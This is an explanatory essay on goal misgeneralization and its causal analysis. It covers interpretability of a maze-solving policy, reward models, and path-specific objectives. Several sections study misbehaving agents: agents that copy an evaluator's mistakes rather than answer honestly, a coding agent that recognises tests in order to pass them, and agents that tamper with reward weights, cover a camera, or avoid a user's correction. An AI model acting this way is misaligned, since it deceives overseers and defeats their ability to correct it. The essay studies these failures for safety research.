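*Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer et al., 2023) examines the internals of one of the mouse networks from the original cheese experiments. During this network's training, the cheese was placed at random within a 5 × 5 region in the upper right corner. The researchers then tested the network in 5,239 mazes where the cheese was outside that region and the routes to the cheese and to the corner split at a "decision square". The mouse reached the cheese in 71.4% of these mazes.

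Whether the mouse went for the cheese depended on the maze. Using three distances, Mini and colleagues correctly predicted whether it would reach the cheese in 82.4% of cases. The mouse was more likely to go for cheese that was close to the corner or to the decision square. The straight-line distance from the decision square to the cheese helped predict the choice even after they accounted for the number of steps, although only the number of steps affects how soon the reward comes.

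A layer about halfway through the network has 128 channels, each a 16 × 16 grid of numbers that roughly corresponds to the maze. By looking at these grids, the researchers found 11 channels with high values where the cheese was. They replaced the values in these channels with values from other mazes. The mouse's most likely move at the decision square changed in 11% of 200 mazes when the cheese was in the same place in the other maze, and in 40% when it was in a different place. The later layers therefore use these channels largely as information about the cheese's location.

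In another experiment, the researchers set a single number in one of the 11 channels to a high value, as if there were cheese at the corresponding place. The mouse often went there, but was less likely to when the place was far from its route to the corner. Similarly, the mouse ignored the location indicated by values copied from a maze with distant cheese. So this network seems able to carry a clear signal for the cheese's location and still steer the mouse toward the corner.

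There are several reasons for caution:

- The 11 channels might encode where the cheese is, or they might be part of what drives the mouse towards it. Changing them would alter its behaviour in both cases.
- When the researchers averaged over every square of the maze instead of just the decision squares, the effects were small. Values from mazes with randomly placed cheese changed the probabilities of moves by 1.26%, compared with 0.88% for cheese in the same place. Mini and colleagues considered this somewhat weaker than their hypothesis predicted.
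- This mouse usually found the cheese. The mice trained with regions of size 1 and 2 didn't pursue cheese outside the 5 × 5 corner, and the study left them out. Those networks are the likeliest to have no representation of distant cheese.

*Localizing goal misgeneralization in a maze solving policy*, a student project, examined a later layer of the same network, where some channels seem to mean "go up" or "go right". When the "go right" channel was strongly active at a decision square, the cheese was to the right in 98% of mazes with cheese in the training region, but in only 33% of mazes with cheese elsewhere. In another 65% of those mazes, the mouse went right and the corner, not the cheese, was to the right. The mouse followed the channel in both conditions.

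The project also tested mazes with the cheese in the bottom right corner. Setting the "go up" channel to zero raised the share of mazes in which the mouse found the cheese from 40% to 52%. A mouse that is less inclined to go up will do better when the cheese is at the bottom, so the increase doesn't show that the change gave the mouse a better goal.

The two studies suggest that the network detects the cheese and then, in some mazes, turns that information into directions to the corner. Neither study traced a single decision through both layers, so the link between the layers is still a guess.

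The goal doesn't seem to be stored in one replaceable part either. Mini and colleagues calculated how the layer's values change when cheese is added to a maze. Subtracting this difference made the mouse much less likely to seek cheese, but adding it had no effect. When they did the same for the corner, adding the difference made the mouse more likely to go there, but subtracting it had no effect. A follow-up with several targets, *How does an agent with multiple goals choose a target*, attributes the choice between them to activity at particular places in the network's grids rather than to specialised channels.

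### How much does past behaviour reveal about the next choice?

An observer who can't interpret the agent's network might try to predict the agent's choices from its behaviour in training. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, calculate how much such an observer can predict. They assume that the agent chooses whatever its internal causal model predicts is best, and that this model is right about the effects of every decision in the training environment. The observer sees the agent's decisions and their outcomes but not the model.

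In their example, a medical AI chooses between treatment 0 and treatment 1. In training, 40% of patients have a certain blood pressure. The AI will then work with patients who also take a second drug, which gives everybody that blood pressure. These are the success rates in training, followed by the predictions of two causal models that both fit the training data perfectly:

| | Treatment 0 | Treatment 1 |
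|---|---|---|
| Training: patients with that blood pressure (40%) | 50% | 100% |
| Training: other patients (60%) | 33% | 33% |
| Everyone takes the second drug, true model | 20% | 80% |
| Everyone takes the second drug, alternative model | 80% | 40% |

The models disagree because nobody has seen how the other 60% of patients would respond with a different blood pressure. The 40% observed give treatment 1 an advantage of 0.4 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.2. The remaining 60% could add or subtract up to 0.6. The AI could therefore believe that treatment 1's advantage is anywhere from −0.4 to 0.8, so an observer can't rule out either choice.

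This calculation assumes that the AI pursues the outcome in the data. Bellot and colleagues also consider an AI that instead pursues a proxy, its own notion of health. If at least 90% of the patients in training who are healthy by the real measure also count as healthy by the proxy, the range widens to between −0.64 and 0.82. If the observer assumes nothing about the proxy, the range is −1 to 1, the widest possible.

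We can apply the same formula to the corridor, scoring success as 1 and failure as 0. Suppose the coin was in cell 1 in 2% of training episodes and the observer knows that the agent pursues the coin. If somebody now puts the coin in cell 1, the advantage the agent sees in going left could be anywhere from −0.96 to 1. If the coin was never in cell 1 during training, the range is −1 to 1.

These ranges are so wide because they allow for a hidden factor that affects both where the coin is and whether touching it earns a reward. If the observer knew that the agent's model excluded such a factor, the observer could conclude from the 2% that the agent expects going left to succeed and going right to fail. Bellot and colleagues similarly find that partial knowledge of the causal structure tightens their bounds. But they also prove that an observer who knows only that some mechanism will change,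 and not how, can't rule out any decision.

An observer of the medical AI is uncertain about both its model and its goal. If the observer learned that the model is correct, they would know the AI predicts that treatment 1 does better by 0.6, but they still wouldn't know whether the AI is trying to achieve that outcome.

### A better world model can lower the reward

A better world model might even make matters worse. Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2022), in *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, consider an agent that plans with a learned transition model, which predicts the next state, and a learned reward model. They point out that a better transition model would probably reduce capability failures. But if the reward model is systematically wrong, the agent would plan more competently towards the wrong goal.

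Suppose the coin is in cell 1 and, in half of the new episodes, the agent's controls work in reverse. An agent with its old world model doesn't take this into account and ends up at the wrong end in those episodes. An agent with an improved world model notices the reversal and always gets to the end it is aiming for. Their average rewards are:

| | Old world model | Improved world model |
|---|---|---|
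| Reward model favours cell 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Reward model favours the coin | 5 | 10 |

Improving the world model doubles the agent's reward if its reward model is right, but an agent with the wrong reward model stops getting the coin, which it previously got by accident half the time. Causal world models are therefore most valuable once something else has ensured that the agent has the right goal.

### A planner that has the right goal by construction

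The same design suggests a way round Lemma 1. Ngo and colleagues describe PlaNet, an agent with separate learned models for estimating the current state, predicting the next state and predicting reward. At every step, it generates many action sequences, predicts the states each would lead to, adds up the predicted rewards, and refines its plan towards the highest-scoring sequences.

The goal of an agent like this is whatever its reward model favours, because it has no separate component where another goal could form. If the reward model is causally correct, giving 10 for touching the coin and nothing for reaching cell 5, and the world model is accurate, the agent will go to the coin wherever it is. Its design rules out going right when it predicts a reward of 10 on the left.

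This is consistent with the lemma, which assumes that training may output any agent that performs perfectly on the training distributions. Here the designer has excluded every agent except those that maximise the reward model. This setup is also the best case for causal representations, because it replaces a vague question about an agent's goal with the question of whether a particular component is correct.

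### What must the reward model get right?

Fitting a reward model rules out some wrong goals. Suppose Ũ is the number of the cell where the agent ends. In training, Ũ has the same optimal policies as the coin goal, so the lemma allows an agent to learn it. But as a reward model, Ũ would predict a reward of 5 for ending in cell 5, where the actual reward is 10, and training would correct the mistake.

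However, a reward model that gives 10 for reaching cell 5 also predicts every training reward correctly. A learning method that treats all perfectly fitting reward models equally may therefore output this one, and the planner would then pursue cell 5 by construction. This moves the ambiguity from the agent's goal to its reward model. The planner has a clear advantage only when the training data distinguish this reward model from the intended one, as in Monster Gridworld, because it would act on what its reward model has learned even where an ordinary policy might not.

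The designer could instead write the reward by hand, giving 10 if the agent's cell equals the coin's cell. The reward then doesn't have to be learned, but in a game with images, an encoder still has to find the coin. If the coin was always beside the end wall in training, the encoder could output the wall's position as the coin's, and the planner would go to the wall even though the reward formula is correct. Causal representation learning has the most to contribute here, since the goal would be right if the coin variable were right. But the encoder needs images with the coin away from the wall, or an assumption that lets it distinguish the two. Unlike a reward model, it could learn from images without rewards.

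A learned reward can be wrong even when its inputs include the right variable. Tien and colleagues' feeding robot had the spoon's position relative to the mouth as an input, but its learned reward still favored moving the spoon past the mouth. A planner searches for whatever scores highest, so it is likely to find errors like this.

### Does the trained agent still plan?

Even a correct reward model determines the goal only if the agent plans with it. Planning all the way to the reward often takes too much computation, so designers may have the agent look a few steps ahead and use a learned value function to estimate the reward beyond that. If the value function has learned to track a proxy instead of the reward, the agent can pursue the proxy even though its reward model is correct.

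Suppose the corridor agent has a perfect reward model and a perfect world model, but its value function comes from training and ignores the coin. With a discount factor of 0.9, it gives cells 2, 3 and 4 the values 8.1, 9 and 10. The coin is now in cell 1 and the agent is in cell 3:

- **Looking one step ahead.** A step left is worth 0.9 × 8.1 = 7.29 and a step right is worth 0.9 × 10 = 9, so the agent goes right. In cell 4, it correctly predicts that entering cell 5 pays nothing, while going back is worth 0.9 × 9 = 8.1. It goes back and repeats this forever.
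- **Looking two steps ahead.** Two steps left reach the coin and are worth 0.9 × 10 = 9. Two steps right are worth 0, and going back and forth is worth 0.81 × 9 = 7.29. The agent goes left and gets the coin.

Looking further ahead fixes this agent because the coin is so near. In a larger world, the reward may be hundreds of steps away and the value function would matter much more. (The one-step agent isn't pursuing cell 5 competently, so by the usual definition it has lost a capability.)

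Another way to save computation is to train a policy on episodes from the world model and let the policy choose the actions, as STICA does. If those episodes always begin with the coin in cell 5, the original ambiguity returns, even though the reward model that scores them is correct.

Many agents have no explicit planner. Ngo and colleagues note that a single network could learn to represent outcomes, predictions and plans in its weights, but they consider the extent to which existing networks do this an open question. In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) describe planning inside a recurrent network that plays the puzzle game Sokoban, and they too say that such mechanisms remain poorly understood. If a network learns to plan on its own, the designer hasn't chosen the goal of its plans, so the argument from construction no longer applies.

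### Could a preference for simple goals break the tie?

Lemma 1 covers only training methods that are indifferent between the agents in question, meaning that, for all the developers know, the method could output either one. A network's inductive bias may well favour one goal, but this gives the developers no assurance unless they know which goal it favours.

A designer could build in a known preference. For example, the method could choose the reward model with the shortest description in terms of causal variables. Suppose the corridor agent has variables for its own cell, the coin's cell and the end wall's cell. Picking one of three variables takes log₂ 3 ≈ 1.6 bits, and picking one of five cells takes log₂ 5 ≈ 2.3 bits. Ignoring the parts that all the rules share, their lengths are:

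| Reward of 10 when the agent's cell equals | Length |
|---|---|
| The coin's cell | 1.6 + 1.6 = 3.2 bits |
| The end wall's cell | 1.6 + 1.6 = 3.2 bits |
| 5 | 1.6 + 2.3 = 3.9 bits |

The preference for the shortest rule eliminates the fixed cell but leaves the coin and the wall tied. The designer could make the coin rule the shortest by leaving out the wall or by adding a variable for "touching a coin", but then the designer's choice of variables would have determined the goal.

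A causal description might still remove some bad reasons for preferring one goal. Ramanauskas and Şimşek mention the argument that we should expect agents to favour colour over shape, because colour is directly present in the pixels while shape has to be learned. If "yellow" and "line" were separate variables, neither would be easier to read from the input, but the agent would have no better reason to prefer lines.

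A preference for simple goals could also consistently pick the wrong one. Suppose the designer wanted the agent to collect coins except when somebody else needs them. If nobody else needed the coins during training, the shortest rule that fits the training data would leave out the exception.

The planner could keep every reward model that fits the training data, instead of choosing one immediately, and compare which action scores highest under each. This fits Moreno Casares's idea of an agent that represents its uncertainty and asks for help. While the coin is in cell 5, going right scores highest under every model. When the coin is in cell 1, going left scores highest under one model and going right under the others, so the agent could stop in cell 3 and ask. This works only if the intended goal is among the candidates, and an agent with no variable for the coin couldn't include that goal.

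## Which of the causes of reward should the goal track?

Even an agent that has a variable for the coin has several causes of reward to choose from. After the agent touches the coin, something has to detect the touch and record the reward in the training data. In a video game, both steps happen inside the program and almost never fail. A robot in a real corridor would need a sensor, and a system that answers questions needs a person or a program to mark its answers.

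### The sensor's report is also a cause

Suppose a sensor watches the coin in the corridor. T is whether the agent touches the coin, J is whether the sensor reports a touch, and R is the recorded reward:

T → J → R

Changing T changes the reward as long as the sensor works. Changing J also changes the reward, even if nobody touches the coin, so the sensor's report is a cause of reward, unlike the torch on the wall, which was only correlated with it. The instruction "Pursue the cause of reward and not its correlates" could therefore mean pursuing either T or J.

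If the sensor makes mistakes, a causal method may even prefer J. Suppose the sensor misses 5% of touches in environment A and 10% in environment B, and never reports a touch that didn't happen:

| What happened | Probability of reward in A | Probability of reward in B |
|---|---|---|
| Agent touched the coin | 0.95 | 0.90 |
| Sensor reported a touch | 1 | 1 |

An invariance method would select the sensor's report (J), because only its relation to reward (R) is the same in both environments. The method works as intended, since J directly causes R. But the designer wanted the agent to touch the coin, and used the sensor only to check whether it had.

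A representation that keeps all the causal ancestors of reward would include both T and J, but wouldn't determine which one the agent pursues. If the sensor is always right in training, T and J are always equal, so the rewards don't distinguish pursuing T from pursuing J. An agent that learned to pursue J would show goal misgeneralization once the sensor could be fooled. If the sensor is sometimes wrong in training, some of the rewards are wrong too.

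### An evaluator who makes predictable mistakes

*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* has a theorem for each of these cases. The paper illustrates the problem with an agent that reads code and predicts whether it is correct. A human engineer labels the code, and the agent gets a reward of 1 if its answer matches the label and 0 otherwise. An honest agent gives the answer it considers most likely to be true, while an "evaluation simulator" gives the answer it expects the engineer to give.

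Theorem 5.1 covers "learnable" mistakes. A mistake is learnable if, given what the agent can see, the engineer's most likely verdict differs from the most likely truth. If the engineer makes such mistakes in training, every robustly capable agent is an evaluation simulator.

For example, suppose the agent can recognise two kinds of faulty code:

| Kind of fault | Engineer labels it faulty | Average reward for "faulty" | Average reward for "correct" |
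|---|---|---|---|
| Obvious, but the engineer occasionally slips | 90% | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Subtle, and the engineer usually misses it | 20% | 0.2 | 0.8 |

The occasional slips do no harm, because "faulty" remains the best answer. For subtle faults, an agent that maximises reward has to answer "correct". Under the conditions of Richens and Everitt's theorems, an agent this capable also has an accurate model of the code, so it already believes the code is faulty, and a better causal model wouldn't make its answer honest.

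The theorem requires the agent to be exactly optimal. If 1% of the training examples had subtle faults, an honest agent would lose only 0.006 reward per answer on average. Training that stopped slightly short of the optimum could therefore produce an honest agent, just as it can leave a proxy goal in place when informative levels are rare. Further training would increase the pressure to copy the engineer.

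The evaluator can also be software. A coding agent that gets reward for passing a set of tests could write a program that recognises those tests and returns the expected answers. The robot policy trained on Robometer's scores had a similar incentive, because the reward model often gave credit for opening the wrong drawer.

### An evaluator who makes no mistakes in training

The designer could restrict training to code that the engineer always labels correctly. The reward would then be right throughout training, but Theorem 5.2 shows that this may not be enough. The evaluator might make no mistakes on the training distributions but make some elsewhere. In that case, a training method that does not distinguish between agents that are robustly capable in training may produce an evaluation simulator instead of an honest agent.

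This follows from the lemma about goal misgeneralization. The goals "say what is true" and "say what the engineer would say" have the same optimal policies in training, but different ones on code with faults too subtle for the engineer to notice.

In the corridor, the designer can separate the coin from cell 5 by moving the coin, because the game still gives the right reward. Separating the truth from the engineer's verdict is harder, because the verdict determines the reward. The designer could plant subtle faults in the code, record them, and reward the agent for finding the ones the engineer missed. This would penalise copying the engineer. But the evaluator would now be the engineer plus the designer's records, and an agent that learned to copy that combined evaluator would still miss faults that neither the engineer nor the designer knew about.

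Better tools can help in a similar way. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* gives the example of Neptune, whose position astronomers could only infer until Johann Galle observed it through a telescope in 1846. Each improvement reduces the number of questions on which honesty and simulation differ, but according to the paper, developers are unlikely ever to be able to observe everything they want to ask about.

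### Changing the evaluator

An agent may also be able to make the evaluator give a wrong verdict. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes two ways to do this. The first is to tamper with the reward function, which is the program that computes the reward, or with the feedback that trains it. The second is to tamper with the program's input, for example by sticking a picture of a coin in front of the camera.

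Their main example is a grid world where the designer wants diamonds, but not rocks, in a goal area. The reward at time t is

R_t = Θ_diamond × (diamonds in the goal area) + Θ_rock × (rocks in the goal area)

Each weight is either +1 or −1. At first, the weights wrongly favour rocks. If the agent visits a user, the weights change to +1 for diamonds and −1 for rocks. The agent can also flip a weight itself by stepping on a particular tile. The analysis predicts that optimal agents of different designs would behave as follows:

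| Design | Treatment of the weights | What it collects |
|---|---|---|
| Maximises the reward it will receive | Sets both to +1 | Rocks and diamonds |
| Judges the future by its current weights, and plans for how changes would affect its later actions | Avoids the user and leaves the tiles alone | Rocks |
| Judges the future by its current weights, and ignores how changes would affect its later actions | Lets the user correct them and leaves the tiles alone | Diamonds |
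| Treats the user's correction as evidence of the intended reward | Visits the user as soon as possible | Diamonds |

An agent of the second design avoids the user because a correction would make it stop collecting rocks later, which scores poorly under its current weights. An agent of the third design plans as if its weights will never change, so it has no reason to prevent or cause a correction.

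The result for the third design assumes that the reward function scores only the state of the world and affects the world only through the agent's actions. If other people could read the reward function, the second assumption would fail, and the agent might have a reason to change the function to convince them that it would cooperate.

In the fourth design, the goal is a cause further back in the chain. The agent pursues what the user intends and uses feedback only to find out what that is. But nobody observes the intended reward directly, so the agent can't learn from data how feedback relates to it. The designer has to specify this relation, and if they get it wrong, the agent may dismiss a valid correction as uninformative.

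Everitt and colleagues assume that the agent pursues the objective its designers give it, and they explicitly set aside the possibility that training produces a model with a different one. Their designs therefore remove only the reasons to tamper that come from the intended objective. Goal misgeneralization could still give an agent another objective that includes tampering.

### The intended cause may exist only in somebody's model

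Even the first link in the chain can be hard to define. The engineer and the agent both have a variable for whether the code is correct, and the theorems assume that developers and agents share all their variables. Wentworth (2020) argues in *The Pointers Problem* that this assumption often fails for the things people value. He represents a person as an agent with a causal model of the world, and points out that the person's values depend mostly on hidden variables in that model, such as whether somebody else is happy. The person can only infer these variables from sights and sounds.

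People also care about the actual values of these variables, not just their own estimates. Somebody who wants a missing friend to be happy wouldn't be satisfied with a false report that the friend is happy. Wentworth considers an AI that learns by showing people pictures of possible worlds and asking them to rank the worlds. If people notice mass killings only when news reports appear in the pictures, the AI may conclude that they object to the reports, which affect their estimates, rather than to the killings, which they actually care about.

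An AI can optimise the actual values of the variables in a person's model only if those variables correspond to something in the world. Wentworth gives the extreme example of somebody who values the happiness of ghosts. If there are no ghosts, an accurate model of the world has no variable for their happiness. If the AI uses the person's model instead, it keeps the variable but makes worse predictions. The pointers problem is to work out which variables in the world, or in another agent's model, correspond to the variables in a person's model, and what "correspond" should mean.

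A milder mismatch could arise in the corridor if the designer wants the agent to collect real money. The agent's causal model may have accurate variables for the shape, colour and position of a yellow disc but none for whether the disc is legal tender, which depends on who made it. If every disc in training is a real coin, the agent can predict its rewards and movements perfectly without that variable. Nothing would lead a method that recovers the variables behind the images to add it.

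Wentworth doesn't think all human concepts have this problem. Trees, for example, form a pattern that occurs in many places, and examining one tree helps predict others. An AI with a very different model of the world could still discover that pattern. Causal representation learning therefore has a better chance of learning concepts that help predict the data. An agent that learned from human language might also acquire concepts like legal tender.

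Human behaviour may not reveal the right variables either. People choose based on their estimates of outcomes, so their choices can't show how they would value an outcome they had misjudged. Their choices are also weak evidence of how much they value the happiness of people they can't affect.

### Removing a path from the objective

If designers can draw the relevant causal diagram, they can use it to change what the agent has a reason to influence. An agent has an "instrumental control incentive" over a variable if influencing it is a way to get more utility. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) gives an informal test, which is whether the choice would matter if the agent could choose its influence on that variable separately from its decision's other effects. The incentive is possible only if the diagram has a path from the decision to utility that passes through the variable.

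Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, propose training on an objective that leaves such paths out. They call part of the environment "delicate" if it is hard to write a reward for and easy to harm by deliberate manipulation. A person's political beliefs are one example. The agent gets credit only for effects on reward that don't pass through the delicate part:

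value of action a = U(a, Z_ā)

Here U is the total reward, Z is the delicate part, and Z_ā is the value Z would have had if the agent had taken a default action ā.

In their example, an agent wants to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long route gives a reward of 1. The short route gives 10, but a person is standing in the way. An ordinary agent pushes the person into a river and takes the short route. With a path-specific objective that holds the person's position fixed, the agent calculates that the short route will still be blocked even if it pushes. It therefore expects to gain nothing by pushing and takes the long route.

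The objective removes the agent's incentive to push the person in, but it doesn't prevent accidents. The agent can also still respond to changes it didn't plan. If it sometimes acts at random and accidentally pushes the person in, it then takes the short route because the way is clear.

Farquhar and colleagues treat reward tampering as a special case. In the corridor, the designer could designate the camera as the delicate part. The agent would then calculate the reward for covering the lens with a picture of a coin as if the lens were still uncovered, so the picture would bring no benefit, and touching the coin would still be worth 10.

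They also tested the method in a simulation where neural networks recommended articles to users, who became more interested in the topics they saw. Three versions of the path-specific objective slowed the change in users' preferences without a meaningful loss of accuracy. But preferences changed somewhat even when the recommendations were random, so removing the incentive to change preferences didn't keep them stable.

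The method depends on several assumptions:

- The designer can identify the delicate part of the environment.
- Side effects on that part are unlikely to be harmful.
- The designer can estimate what would have happened to it by default. Over more than one time step, experiments alone can't determine the path-specific effect, so this takes further assumptions or a good simulation.

Even if all these assumptions hold, the method wouldn't solve the code-checking problem. The agent there predicts the engineer's verdict and gives a matching answer without influencing the verdict, so there is no path through the engineer to remove. Like the designs against tampering, a path-specific objective works only if the agent learns to pursue it.

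### Feedback on what the agent believes

The claim that no training strategy is certain to produce an honest agent applies when feedback depends only on behaviour. An honest agent and an evaluation simulator could give the same answers in training but calculate them differently, so feedback on their internal states might distinguish them. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* suggests this as future work.

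Everitt and colleagues analyse a related proposal, made by Bill Hibbard in 2012, to base the reward on the agent's belief about the world instead of the camera image. An agent that has stuck a picture over the lens can still remember doing so and believe that it hasn't touched the coin. Under Hibbard's proposal, it would then get no reward for the picture.

This requires the reward function to read the agent's beliefs accurately. An agent might encode 90% confidence in the first of two possibilities as (0.9, 0.1) before retraining and as (0.1, 0.9) afterward. A reward function built for the first encoding would then reward the opposite of what the designer wanted. An agent could also exploit the reward function by entering internal states that the function misreads. Finally, the agent's observations must sometimes show whether it has done the task. Otherwise, its beliefs may not contain that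 information.

If developers look for the code-checking agent's belief about the code by searching for an internal signal that matches the engineer's labels, they may instead find the agent's prediction of the engineer's verdict. The belief and the prediction agree on every training example, so the original ambiguity also affects this search.

A causal representation could help if the agent stores the truth about the code and the engineer's verdict as separate variables. If developers told the agent that the engineer has only a minute to check each piece of code, its prediction of the verdict should change, while its belief about the code should stay the same. This test could distinguish the two variables without anybody knowing whether the code was correct. Developers could then reward answers that match the belief instead of the verdict. Nobody has shown that this would work, and the agent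 might learn to change the signal that the developers read instead of answering honestly.
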